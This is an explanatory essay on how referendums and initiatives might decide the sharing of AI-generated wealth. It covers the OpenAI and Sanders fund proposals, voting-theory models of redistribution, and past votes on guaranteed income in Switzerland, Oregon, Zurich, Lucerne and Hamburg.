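# Public Votes on Redistribution and the Sharing of AI-Generated Wealth

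## What wealth is at issue and what kinds of public vote exist

Referendums and citizens' initiatives let the public decide a question of law or policy directly. Swiss and American voters have used them for more than a century to decide on taxes, pensions and public spending. Voters might also use them to decide how a society shares the wealth that artificial intelligence (AI) creates. It is harder to say whether such a vote would be legitimate, meaning that even the people who lost would have good reason to treat the result as binding.

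In April 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed a national fund that would pay citizens a return from AI. In June Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill to give the public half the stock of the largest AI companies. In November Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and Californians voted on a tax on billionaires' wealth. No electorate appears to have voted yet specifically on sharing AI wealth, so the evidence on how voters would treat it comes from analogous votes, mostly on guaranteed incomes, taxes on the rich and money from natural resources.

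### What AI-generated wealth consists of

AI-generated wealth means the profits, other income and share values that come from building and using AI systems. Profit is what a company has left in a given period after paying its costs. Share value is the price investors will pay today for a claim on the company's future profits, so it can be very high even when the company makes no profit.

The leading AI developers are close to that case. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reviewed the figures Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator. The company took in $17 billion in the three months to September 30, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but made an operating loss of $567 million, meaning its costs slightly exceeded its sales. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing power it had bought at short notice, which costs much more than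 capacity under multi-year contracts. Its costs also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, it reported a margin of 15%. The company can fairly be described as close to break-even and growing very fast.

Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion, mostly because the company had become more valuable. It had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As the shares become more valuable, so does the lender's right to them, and accounting rules make the company book that increase as a cost. Over the first nine months of the year, revenue was $33.2 billion and the net loss was $104 billion, of which $94 billion was an accounting charge related to financing agreements, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly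 revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

The wealth is in the share price. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), and at about $1.5 trillion in November. That gain of more than $500 billion is roughly sixteen times the company's sales from January to September, but it rests on a forecast. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, quoted an investment chief who found the valuation "too rich for our tastes" given how little anyone knows about the eventual size of the market. If he is right, much of this wealth will disappear before anyone spends it.

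Some AI companies make large profits, especially those that sell the equipment. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and other developers buy in a similar way. The chipmaker Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, with $107.6 billion of it from data centers. Its net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is nearly four times Anthropic's total sales for a quarter.

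A ballot measure taxing AI profits in 2026 would collect a lot from Nvidia and almost nothing from the companies that build the models. An ordinary income tax would do little better, because US law generally taxes the gain on a share only when the owner sells it. The proposals that have drawn the most attention would therefore tax the shares themselves. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* reports that Sanders told the Senate he wanted to tax the stock, which he called "something that is far more valuable" than profits.

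### The two main proposals

OpenAI set out its version in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a 13-page paper. The company called the ideas "early and exploratory" and invited others to choose among them "through the democratic process". The central idea is a public wealth fund, which is a publicly owned investment fund. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), the government would manage the fund and AI companies would supply part of the starting money. The fund would invest in AI firms and in other businesses that adopt the technology, then distribute the returns to citizens. The obvious model is Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend. The paper also contains conventional tax ideas. Angelo's *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (2026) highlights higher taxes on corporate income and on the capital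 gains of the richest, along with possible taxes on automated labor.

OpenAI has discussed starting such a fund with its own stock. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked with White House officials for more than a year about donating between 1 and 5% of the company, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI proposes handing over up to 5% stake to US government*, which relied on Financial Times reporting. The two sides had not agreed on final terms. In July a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the conversations were very preliminary and that the aim was for other AI developers to hand over similar stakes (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026).

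Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, is much larger and mandatory. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centers, AI chips and computing equipment, advanced robotics, or AI models that meet a training threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations. Each company would have to issue new shares to the US Treasury until the Treasury held half of the total. A company with 100 shares, for example, would issue another 100. It would pay no cash, and existing owners would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. Sanders calls this a one-time tax, which is not quite accurate, because the company would also owe the fund matching shares whenever it issued more stock, including stock for employees.

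A company that runs AI alongside other businesses would have 90 days to separate them, so that the public's half covered only the AI business. The president would nominate seven commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and they would manage the fund and vote its shares.

The sum behind the promised payment is short. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, put the fund's value at $7 trillion at the share prices of June 2026. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year:

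5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion a year

$350 billion ÷ about 340 million people ≈ $1,030 each

That is the source of the figure "more than $1,000" for everyone in America, and the arithmetic is correct. But under the bill no payment could require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come largely from dividends. Munis (2026), in *Make AI work for ordinary people*, pointed out that several of the most valuable companies make no profit to distribute. Nvidia is profitable, but it pays a dividend of only 25 cents a share each quarter on roughly 24 billion shares, and half of that would come to about $35 a year for each American. Half of its profit, at the rate of its latest quarter, would be about $130 billion a year, a little over a third of the amount required. The commissioners could use the fund's votes to press for bigger dividends, but that would take cash that the companies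 now spend on computing power.

When reporters raised this, Sanders replied that the public could not lose money on stock it had not paid for. That is true, but the $1,000 is still a projection, not an entitlement. Congress would also have to approve the money each year, and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of checks.

OpenAI's offer is too small to raise that difficulty. The Next Web (2026) calculated that 5% of OpenAI, at the $852 billion valuation of its March funding round, would be worth about $42.6 billion. Shared equally, that is a one-off stake of around $125 a person, and a 5% yearly payout on it would be about $6. Adding 5% of Anthropic at its November price would bring the yearly figure to $17. The fund would need far bigger stakes or a very long run of growth to pay amounts that a household would notice.

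The two plans otherwise have much in common. Altman met Sanders in June and told him he agreed that the public should own equity in AI companies but could not support a 50% stake. President Trump has also favored public stakes, without naming a size. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, and Munis found no official cosponsors.

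Scott Stanford, in an op-ed for The Information, complained that every such proposal ends with the government holding equity and doesn't explain how citizens would get any money. That is unfair to Sanders, whose bill at least has a payout rule, but it fits the OpenAI talks well. In *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, Schena (2026), who has studied state investment funds for nearly twenty years, listed what a government would have to settle first: how it gets the stock, who picks the companies, how the holdings produce income, and what happens if share prices fall. He also noted that income from the stakes Washington already holds in companies such as Intel has no set purpose.

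Any of these points could go on a ballot, but combining them in one vote is awkward. Sanders's plan is as much about control as about money, because the commissioners would put representatives on company boards, with instructions to promote worker welfare and public safety even against the interests of other shareholders. A voter may want the dividend but not government representatives on company boards, and a single yes-or-no vote on the bill as written could not record that preference.

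### Kinds of public vote

An initiative is a law or constitutional change that citizens propose by petition. The organizers write the text, and if they collect a set number of signatures, the government must put it to a vote. In a referral, the legislature writes the measure and asks voters to approve it. Swiss citizens can also collect 50,000 signatures within 100 days to force a vote on a law that parliament has just passed. They can block the law this way but cannot write a replacement.

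Opponents of an initiative can answer it with a counter-measure, a rival proposal on the same ballot that would weaken, replace or cancel the first. In Switzerland, parliament often proposes a milder version, and voters may approve both and mark which they prefer if both pass. California doesn't ask voters for this preference. If they approve two conflicting measures, the one with more yes votes prevails, so a well-funded opponent has a reason to sponsor a rival measure as well as campaign against the original.

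An advisory vote does not legally bind the government, though it may bind it politically. The law that set up Britain's 2016 vote on leaving the European Union did not require ministers to act on the result, but they had promised voters that they would.

Public votes also differ in whether they make ordinary law or change a constitution. A later legislature can usually amend or repeal an ordinary law, though some places protect laws that voters made. California's legislature needs the voters' consent to alter one unless the original measure allows changes. A constitutional provision binds the legislature, and usually only another public vote can undo it, so it appeals to people who fear that politicians will raid a fund or cancel a dividend. But because it is hard to change, it is a poor place to set fixed amounts for something whose market value can rise by half in six months.

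Switzerland is the main country where citizens can start binding national votes on almost any subject. A national initiative needs 100,000 signatures within 18 months and can only change the constitution, so even a proposal for a tax or a cash payment must be written as a constitutional article. To pass, it needs a majority of voters nationwide and a majority of the cantons, the Swiss equivalent of states.

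About half the US states allow initiatives, some for ordinary laws, some for constitutional amendments and some for both. Every state except Delaware requires voters to approve constitutional amendments that the legislature proposes. The country holds no national votes on laws or amendments. Congress passes federal laws, and state legislatures or special conventions ratify amendments to the federal constitution. Voters therefore cannot enact the federal funds that OpenAI and Sanders have proposed, but they could enact a state tax or a state fund, within the limits of federal law.

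### Bias, wording and legitimacy

Status-quo bias, a preference for the existing arrangement because it is the existing one, can affect any such vote. It differs from ordinary caution, since a voter may have good reasons to distrust an untested fund. The way to tell them apart is to imagine the positions reversed. Suppose the public already owned half of every AI company and the ballot offered to give the shares to private investors. If a voter would reject that, and would also reject creating the public stake today, even with the costs and risks of switching set aside, the voter is favoring whatever is in place.

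A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because of how someone describes an option, even though the option itself is the same. Sanders's plan is unusually open to this effect. Legally, it is an excise tax that takes half of a company, but he calls it a "direct ownership stake" for the public in his press statement. Both descriptions are accurate, and voters might answer differently depending on which one the ballot title used.

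People use the word "legitimacy" in three senses. Lawyers often mean legal validity, which is whether the vote followed the rules and whether the courts will uphold the result. Political scientists who run surveys often mean acceptance, which is whether people, particularly the losers, go along with the outcome. Philosophers usually mean a decision's right to be treated as binding, which is the sense in dispute when someone asks whether a majority may set the terms for sharing AI wealth.

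A vote can be lawful, accepted by the public, or morally justified without being all three. A state could hold a lawful vote to seize the savings of an unpopular minority, and the public might willingly accept it, even though the majority had no right to do it. A court could strike down a tax on AI shares for reasons unrelated to fairness, even if nearly everyone thought the vote was proper. A founder who moves abroad to escape a tax has refused to accept the result, but that alone does not show that the voters were wrong to impose it.

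## What voting theory predicts about dividing a shared sum

Since the 1970s economists have modeled votes on sharing money, usually assuming that every voter wants as large a payment as possible. Real voters are less selfish, and many have views about who deserves what. The models are still useful because they show how much the outcome depends on which proposals reach the ballot and what happens if voters reject them.

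### Majority cycles

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have $90 to divide by majority vote, and someone has suggested these four divisions:

| Proposal | Ann | Ben | Cara | Loses to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 50 | 0 | Y |
| Y | 50 | 0 | 40 | Z |
| Z | 0 | 40 | 50 | X |
| Equal shares | 30 | 30 | 30 | X, Y and Z |

Ann and Cara both get more under Y than under X, so Y wins by two votes to one. Ben and Cara then prefer Z to Y, and Ann and Ben prefer X to Z, which brings the group back to X. Economists call this a majority cycle. Equal shares don't prevent the cycle, because any two of the three can vote to take the third person's $30 and split it.

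The same thing happens with any division and any larger number of voters. Somebody always has some money, and everyone else can outvote that person and take it. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in the 1970s that when a decision has several dimensions, a chain of majority votes usually leads from any proposal to any other. In the example, two votes lead from equal shares to Ann having almost all the money. Ann and Cara vote for Y, which leaves Ben with nothing, and then Ann and Ben vote for a division that gives Ann $88 and the other two $1 each.

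Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2003), in *The Banks Set and the Uncovered Set in Budget Allocation Problems*, describe a rule that discards a proposal if some rival beats both it and every proposal it beats. The rule leaves only a few proposals in some budget problems, but it discards essentially none when the problem is only to divide money among individuals.

Cara could have avoided the $1 by looking ahead and voting against Y. Earlier theorists therefore thought that far-sighted voters would limit the power of an agenda setter, the person who decides which proposals come to a vote. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, found that this limit disappears if the setter can choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. To apply their argument to the same $90, suppose Dana chairs the meeting, has no vote and wants the money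 for herself.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 31 | 31 | 0 | 28 |
| After round 2 | 32 | 0 | 1 | 57 |
| After round 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 87 |

In every round Dana offers each of two voters a dollar more than they have and keeps the rest. Ben and Cara can see from the beginning that they will end up with $1 and $2. But if they vote no in round 1, Dana can use the two remaining rounds to reach the division that gives Ben nothing and Cara $1, so each of them gets a dollar more by voting yes.

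Three rounds are always enough when a simple majority decides and the setter can hand out money. With only one round Dana would get $28, and Ali and colleagues note that negotiations with no deadline also restrain the setter severely. The model therefore gives more reason to worry about a legislature working toward a budget deadline than about a single public vote. The model also covers decisions that aren't about money. A setter who can attach payments to a proposal about, say, who sits on company boards can get her way on the boards too.

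Requiring everyone to receive the same amount removes the cycle, because there is only one way to divide the whole $90 equally. Ann and Ben can no longer combine against Cara. If the money comes from a flat tax on the voters themselves, they only have to choose the rate. Suppose the three voters' favorite rates are 10%, 30% and 50%, and each likes a rate less the further it is from their favorite. Then 30% beats every alternative, because two voters prefer it to anything lower and two prefer it to anything higher. The voter who favors 30% is called the median voter, because as many people want a higher rate as want a lower one.

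*Redistribution with Needs* (2024), a study of rules for sharing income among people whose needs differ, reaches a similar result in a more general setting. Normally no rule can be expected to win against all others, but a winner always exists if voters must choose within certain families of rules that run from one extreme to another. Such restrictions can exclude better options. *Politics and Income Taxes* (Berliant and Boyer, 2022), a survey of this literature, points out that for any flat tax, some graduated tax would generally make some people better off and nobody worse off. But when voters can propose any graduated tax, the voting cycles usually return.

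This is an argument for writing equal payments of AI-generated wealth into the measure itself. Sanders's bill would instead let Congress decide how to use the money, so a legislature with a yearly deadline would handle the part of the decision most prone to voting cycles.

### The median voter's tax rate

Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, used the median voter to explain why governments had grown. In their model, everyone pays the same share of earnings in tax and receives the same payment back. Voters take into account that higher taxes make people work less. People who don't work want whatever rate raises the most money. People with average or higher earning power don't gain from the scheme and want a rate of zero. Among everyone else, the lower a person's income, the higher the rate they want.

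A simplified version is easier to calculate. Let *M* be mean income, *y* a voter's own income and *t* the tax rate, and suppose the tax raises (*t* − *t*²/2) × *M* per person. The *t*²/2 represents income that disappears because people work less or hide what they earn, so a 20% tax raises 18% of mean income and a 40% tax raises 32%. After paying the tax and receiving the payment, the voter has:

(1 − *t*) × *y* + (*t* − *t*²/2) × *M*

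Raising the rate slightly costs the voter an amount proportional to *y* and increases the payment by an amount proportional to (1 − *t*) × *M*. The voter's favorite rate is the one at which these are equal:

*y* = (1 − *t*) × *M*, so *t* = 1 − *y*/*M*

If the median voter earns 60 and the mean is 100, the winning rate is 1 − 60/100 = 40%. The median voter pays 24 and gets back 32. If AI then makes the rich much richer, raising the mean to 150 while the median stays at 60, the winning rate becomes 60%, and the median voter pays 36 and gets back 63. Without the loss from *t*²/2, everyone earning less than the mean would want a 100% tax on income, which is why Meltzer and Richard thought incentives had to be part of the explanation.

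The theory therefore predicts that if AI concentrates wealth at the top, voters should choose higher taxes. This depends on the new wealth counting as taxable income, and rising share prices mostly don't. Meltzer and Richard left capital out of their model, though they noted that a retired person with a lot of property would rationally vote to tax wages and oppose taxing property. *The Politics of Flat Taxes* (Carroll, Dolmas and Young, 2018) includes capital in a model of majority voting on flat taxes. Voters in that model choose no tax on wages, some tax on capital income and on consumption, and generally low payments to themselves. For supporters of an AI dividend, the tax on capital is encouraging but the low payments are not.

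Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017) write in *Inequality and the Size of Government* that the data often contradict the prediction that inequality leads to more redistribution. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* tested the prediction on US states from 1979 to 1991 and found little support, unlike an earlier test by Meltzer and Richard. *Inequality and the size of US state government* (2021) is more directly relevant because it separates inequality in capital income, the form most AI wealth takes, from inequality in earnings from work. States with more inequality in capital income tended to have smaller governments, the opposite of the prediction. This is only a correlation, and owners of capital can move between states more easily than between countries.

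The idea that the middle voter decides has held up better. Groot and van der Linde (2016), in *Income inequality, redistribution and the position of the decisive voter*, estimated whose preferred tax rate governments in rich countries actually adopt. On average it was someone near the middle of the income distribution, though countries differed a good deal. Corneo and Neher (2015), in *Democratic Redistribution and Rule of the Majority*, used surveys, so they didn't have to assume that people vote only for their own financial benefit. They found that most democracies deliver the amount of redistribution the median voter wants. The weak point is therefore probably the formula for what that voter wants, since people whose incomes fall further behind the average don't reliably want more redistribution.

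*Voting, Inequality and Redistribution* (Borck 2007) surveys models in which greater inequality need not bring more redistribution. In some, the result depends on who votes. In others, it depends on tax avoidance, public pensions or services the state provides. If poorer people stay at home and the median income among voters is 80, the winning rate in the example falls from 40% to 20%. A flat-tax model also can't represent a separate rate for the rich, which many ballot measures propose. Berliant and Boyer list the sharp fall in top US income tax rates over the past 50 years among the trends that older theories struggle to explain.

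### Take-it-or-leave-it proposals

Meltzer and Richard regarded the median voter as decisive in elections on a single issue. Referendums resemble such elections, but voters in them rarely choose a tax rate. They accept or reject one proposal, and if it fails, a fallback applies, usually the existing law.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out what follows when one group controls the proposal. Suppose the median voter wants the public to own 20% of the AI companies and minds an overshoot exactly as much as a shortfall. If the public owns nothing now, the fallback is 0, which is 20 points away from what the voter wants. A stake of 40% is also 20 points away, so the voter will accept anything up to 40%. If the public already owns 10%, the voter will accept only up to 30%. The highest proposal that can pass is:

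2 × (the median voter's preferred level) − (the fallback)

A sponsor who wants a large public stake therefore benefits from a bad fallback. Once the fallback reaches the median voter's preferred level, no larger proposal can pass. On these assumptions, Sanders's 50% stake could win a national vote only if the median voter wanted at least 25%. In this model, AI companies also have a selfish reason to hand over a small stake early. A 5% donation of the kind OpenAI has discussed would lower the largest stake this voter would accept from 40% to 35%.

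Oregon's school budgets offered a way to test this. The state let each school district raise a certain amount of tax without a vote, based on what the district had spent in 1916 plus 6% a year. A district that had spent little in 1916 could therefore raise almost nothing without asking voters. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things being equal, those districts would end up spending more, because their voters faced a choice between a generous budget and almost no school. They concluded that a large majority may be better off when officials can impose a modest tax without a vote. The statistical test of the spending prediction was still under way at the time of the 1978 paper.

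The agenda setter in this model wants to spend as much as possible, like a school superintendent who wants a larger school budget. The same logic applies to a sponsor who wants to spend very little. If nothing is in place now, a median voter who wants 20% will still accept 5% because it is better than nothing, and will get 20% only if someone proposes it.

The main assumption that can fail is that the sponsor has a monopoly on proposals. Romer and Rosenthal thought their model suited California-style initiatives because producing a rival proposal is expensive, but AI companies and their shareholders could easily pay for a counter-measure. This competition should pull the result toward the median voter, provided that one of the rivals is aiming there. A voter may dislike an overshoot more than a shortfall. If going over hurts twice as much, the 40% limit drops to 30%. The model also assumes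 that the sponsor knows what voters will accept. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal 1979) extended the analysis to uncertain turnout and to a series of elections. A sponsor who is unsure who will vote has good reason to ask for less than the maximum.

With AI, it is unclear what voters will face if a measure fails, because jobs and incomes may change even if the law does not. If voters come to expect mass unemployment without a measure, they will accept a more extreme one than they would choose if they could pick from every option, so a sponsor would benefit from waiting for a crisis.

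### Uncertainty about who gains

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, asked why voters reject reforms that would make the country richer and that most people would like once they had them. Suppose 100 people vote on a reform. Forty of them know that they will gain $10 each. Among the other 60, 15 will gain $10 and 45 will lose $4, but none of the 60 knows which group they are in. Each can expect:

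(15 × $10 − 45 × $4) ÷ 60 = −$0.50

All 60 vote no and the reform fails. If it had gone ahead, 55 people would have gained and voted to keep it, and the group would have been $370 better off. Nobody has made a mistake or shown status-quo bias in the psychological sense.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that leaves most of them worse off. In an example from Fernandez and Rodrik, worked out here for 100 people, ten know they will gain $30 each. Of the other 90, 20 will gain $30 and 70 will lose about $6.70, but none of them knows which group they will be in, so each expects to gain about $1.50. Everyone votes yes, 70 people discover they have lost, and they repeal the reform at the next vote.

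Voters can correct the mistake of adopting a bad reform, because living under it shows them who lost, but they learn nothing from a good reform they rejected and so reject it again for the same reason. Voters who foresee a repeal may also turn down a reform they would have accepted as permanent, because the gains from a temporary one may not cover the cost of adjusting to it. The main historical cases of reforms gaining support after adoption are the trade reforms that authoritarian governments imposed in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey. Business owners opposed these reforms at first but later became the reforms' strongest defenders. Washington State may be a democratic example, since its voters turned down an income tax on high earners and later kept a capital gains tax that was already in force.

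Ciccone's (1998) reply, also titled *Resistance to Reform*, disputed how general the bias is. In his simplest case, nobody knows who will gain, and uncertainty blocks only policies that reduce total income. This holds in the example above. If all 100 people were equally uncertain, each would expect to gain $3.70 and the reform would pass unanimously. It fails because 40 people already know that they will gain, which leaves worse odds for everyone else. Ciccone also argued that people change what they do to benefit from a new policy, for instance by moving into an industry it favors. This creates new supporters after the vote, so a reform may survive even if a fully informed electorate would have rejected it.

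An equal dividend from AI wealth avoids part of the problem because every voter knows they would get a check, but some can't tell what the policy would cost them. Someone with a retirement account full of Nvidia shares can see that Sanders's bill would halve each share's claim on the company, while someone who could lose their job if AI investment moved abroad can't tell whether that will happen. The model predicts that the dividend will have trouble winning a vote if enough voters face that kind of uncertainty and their likely loss is large compared with the dividend.

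In the example, the 55 winners could promise to compensate the losers in full for about $3.27 each and still be well ahead. If the 60 uncertain voters believed the promise, they would vote yes. Fernandez and Rodrik doubted that such promises would be credible, because after the reform the winners are a majority and can vote to stop paying. A promise written into a constitution would have the same weakness where a simple majority of voters can amend it.

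## Votes on guaranteed income

Voters have mostly rejected equal payments, although in theory these are the easiest way for a majority to divide money, because voters only have to agree on the amount. A guaranteed income is regular cash that the state pays without requiring work, so it resembles the dividends that OpenAI and Sanders have proposed. The first five votes in the table were on guaranteed incomes or similar payments, and all five failed. The sixth was on a state pension.

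| Vote | Proposal | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, June 2016 | Permanent income for all residents, with the amount and funding left to a later law | 23.1% |
| Zurich, September 2022 | Trial lasting at least three years | 46.1% |
| Lucerne, November 2023 | Trial on the same terms | 30.9% |
| Oregon, November 2024 | Permanent yearly rebate from a tax on large companies' sales | 22.5% |
| Hamburg, October 2025 | Trial | 37.3% |
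| Switzerland, March 2024 | One extra monthly payment a year for pensioners | 58.3% |

### Switzerland's vote on a principle

In 2016 Switzerland voted on a three-sentence constitutional article, which Social Europe's *The Worldwide March To Basic Income* (2016) gives in English. The article required the country to introduce an unconditional basic income that would let everyone live in dignity and take part in public life, and it left the income's level and funding to a later law. The initiative's committee suggested 2,500 francs a month for adults and 625 for children, but neither figure was in the article.

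The organizers were artists, writers, intellectuals and business people with no party behind them. *Kein Ja, aber breite Diskussionen zur Vision eines Grundeinkommens* (Gsteiger, 2019) describes how they tipped eight million small coins onto the square outside parliament and handed out 1,000 ten-franc notes to commuters at Zurich's main station. They knew they would probably lose and wanted a national debate. The government put the cost at 208 billion francs a year, or 35% of the country's economic output, and expected to save 55 billion on existing benefits. The lower house of parliament rejected the idea by 146 votes to 14, and no one in the upper house supported it.

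Yes voters faced this risk too. The same parliament would have written the law and might have set the income well below 2,500 francs, though the promise of a dignified life would have required some minimum.

Swiss voters rejected a guaranteed income on 5 June 2016 by 1,897,528 votes to 568,660, with every canton against, according to the official count by the Bundesrat (2016), the Swiss government. In *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 5. Juni 2016*, Colombo, De Rocchi and colleagues (2016) analyzed interviews with 1,513 eligible voters from the two weeks after the vote. They found that household income made no significant difference to how people voted. This fits poorly with Meltzer and Richard's model, in which poorer voters favor larger payments because they gain the most from them.

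Political views mattered much more. Among people who wanted a stronger state, 40% voted yes, compared with 14% of those who wanted a larger role for the market. Only the Greens and the tiny Pirate Party recommended a yes vote, and even Green supporters split 56 to 44. The Social Democrats recommended a no vote, but 39% of their supporters voted yes.

Most no voters doubted that the country could afford the payment, and 56% mentioned the loss of incentives to work. These objections overlap, because opponents argued that the organizers' published funding plan left out the tax revenue that would be lost as people worked less. When interviewers read out arguments from the campaign, 88% of no voters agreed that the income was unaffordable and 86% agreed that it would destroy the incentive to work. Many voters also thought it would be harmful for Switzerland to act alone, including 65% of no voters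 and 36% of yes voters.

The 23% yes vote probably overstates support for actually adopting the plan. Among yes voters, 30% gave as their first reason that the idea was good in principle or deserved discussion, and 22% agreed that the country couldn't afford it. Because the measure was widely expected to fail, people could vote yes to express sympathy with little risk that the plan would be adopted.

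Swiss newspapers blamed the defeat on the proposal's vagueness, its lack of detail on funding and fear of the unknown, according to The Local, an English-language news site. OxPol, the University of Oxford's politics blog, later asked whether campaigners elsewhere should promote the principle of a basic income or a concrete plan with an amount and a funding source.

### Oregon's plan with a tax attached

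In November 2024, Oregon voters considered a specific plan, Measure 118. Corporations in the state pay either a tax on their profits or a minimum tax based on their sales, whichever is higher. The minimum tax was capped at $100,000. The measure would have removed the cap and added 3% of Oregon sales above $25 million, so a company with $125 million in sales would have owed about $3 million more in minimum tax. The state would have divided the new revenue equally among everyone who lived in Oregon for more than 200 days a year.

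The measure set no fixed payment, since the amount depended on how much the tax raised. An early campaign estimate was $750 a person. By the time of the vote, the usual estimate was $1,600, as in Axios' *Where Oregon's ballot measures stand* (2024).

The opposition was unusually broad. Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 118, Corporate Tax Revenue Rebate for Residents Initiative (2024)* lists Nike, Intel and the state's main business groups alongside the Oregon AFL-CIO, the teachers' and nurses' unions and Tax Fairness Oregon. The Democratic governor, Tina Kotek, said the measure would "punch a huge hole in the state budget". This was a worry partly because a higher minimum tax would have moved some companies off the profits tax, which pays for public services. The state would also have had to replace any federal benefits that residents lost because of the rebate.

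Supporters raised about $830,000 and spent $703,000 collecting signatures. The main committee against the measure raised $17.5 million, and its largest donor was a grocery industry group. A supermarket may keep only two or three cents of profit from each dollar of sales, so a 3% tax on sales could take all of that profit.

Jefferson Public Radio (2024) reported that opponents flooded the state with advertisements calling the measure a hidden sales tax, a serious charge in Oregon, which has no general sales tax. The legislature's analysts expected a fairly mild effect, with prices 1.3% higher by 2030. At that rate, a resident would have had to spend about $123,000 a year before higher prices canceled out the estimated $1,600 rebate. Most households would therefore have gained more from the rebate than they lost to higher prices, though this leaves out any cuts to services or loss of jobs.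 Voters still rejected the measure by 77.5% to 22.5%.

Oregon has no official survey of voters' reasons. Its plan was much more specific than Switzerland's and did equally badly, so vagueness is unlikely to have been the main problem in Switzerland. Stating who would pay removed one objection but gave opponents a new one. Campaign spending can't fully explain Oregon's result either, since the Swiss plan lost by the same margin after what Colombo and colleagues describe as a lukewarm campaign. Some progressive groups that favor a basic income disliked paying the rebate to rich Oregonians, so the measure also lost support on the left.

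### Votes on trials

A trial ought to be easier to accept than a permanent guaranteed income because it costs less and is temporary. Zurich's initiative, described in Stadt Zürich's official voting booklet, *Zürich stimmt ab* (2022), asked the city to pay a group of residents a monthly income for at least 36 months and compare them with a control group. The income could not be lower than the city's social minimum plus the allowance it gives to people on benefits who work. The payment would shrink as a participant's other income rose, eventually reaching zero. The city would fund the trial but could seek outside money, and the organizers estimated the extra cost at 20 million francs.

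The city government replied that paid work was still the most important way to support people and that the trial would teach it very little. The city council opposed the initiative by 53 votes to 8. The eight included the left-wing Alternative List, which wanted voters to decide without official advice and doubted that the trial would produce clear findings. In the public vote, 53.9% of voters rejected the initiative, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss city votes to reject basic income experiment*.

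Campaigners filed the same demand in Lucerne, according to Stadt Luzern's *Initiative «Wissenschaftlicher Pilotversuch Grundeinkommen»* (2023), and 69% voted no. In Stadt Luzern's *Deutliches Nein zur Initiative «Wissenschaftlicher Versuch Grundeinkommen»* (2023), Martin Merki, the city's head of social affairs, said that residents had recognized how little the project would reveal and didn't want to devalue paid work or spend city money on the project. Merki had opposed the initiative, and his account is not survey evidence.

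The two results differ by 15 points on nearly identical text, so local politics matters a lot. In 2016, the national plan had also won less support in the canton of Lucerne (18%) than in the canton of Zurich (25%). The trials did better than the national plan partly because they were put to city voters. The almost entirely urban canton of Basel-Stadt gave the permanent national plan 36% in 2016, more than the city of Lucerne later gave a trial.

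On October 12, 2025, Hamburg rejected a trial of guaranteed income by 357,619 votes to 212,680 (Statistisches Amt für Hamburg und Schleswig-Holstein, *Endgültige Ergebnisse der Volksentscheide "Hamburg testet Grundeinkommen" und "Hamburger Zukunftsentscheid"*, 2025). The trial also needed yes votes from a fifth of the electorate, or 262,609 people, and fell about 50,000 short. The organizers had planned to hold the vote on the same day as the federal election, when turnout is much higher, but the federal government collapsed and the election was moved up to February.

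On the day Hamburg's voters rejected the basic income trial, almost exactly the same number of people voted on a stricter climate law, and 53.2% approved it. The trial had critics on the left. Basic Income Today's *Voters in Hamburg, Germany decline to experiment with basic income by referendum* reports that the Hans Böckler Foundation, which has links to the trade unions, called basic income a potential "Trojan horse". Its researchers feared that governments would use the cost as a reason to cut pensions and other benefits, and that employers would pay lower wages once the state covered part of people's living costs.

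A rejected trial is in one way stronger evidence that voters oppose guaranteed income itself than a rejected permanent scheme. Voters can turn down a permanent income because it is unaffordable, but Zurich's trial would have cost around 45 francs per resident over three years. Fernandez and Rodrik's argument that people reject reforms when they can't tell who would gain also applies less, since a trial is the obvious way to find out. The results would not matter, though, to someone who objects on principle to paying people who could work, and the defeats suggest that there are many such voters.

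The Zurich vote is weaker evidence in another way. Nearly everyone in the city would have helped pay for the trial, but only a small group would have received anything. Participants would have known the money would stop, so few would have given up a career, and the trial could not have shown the effects of higher taxes across a whole country. A person could sensibly reject such an experiment and still vote for a dividend that everyone receives.

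### The thirteenth pension payment

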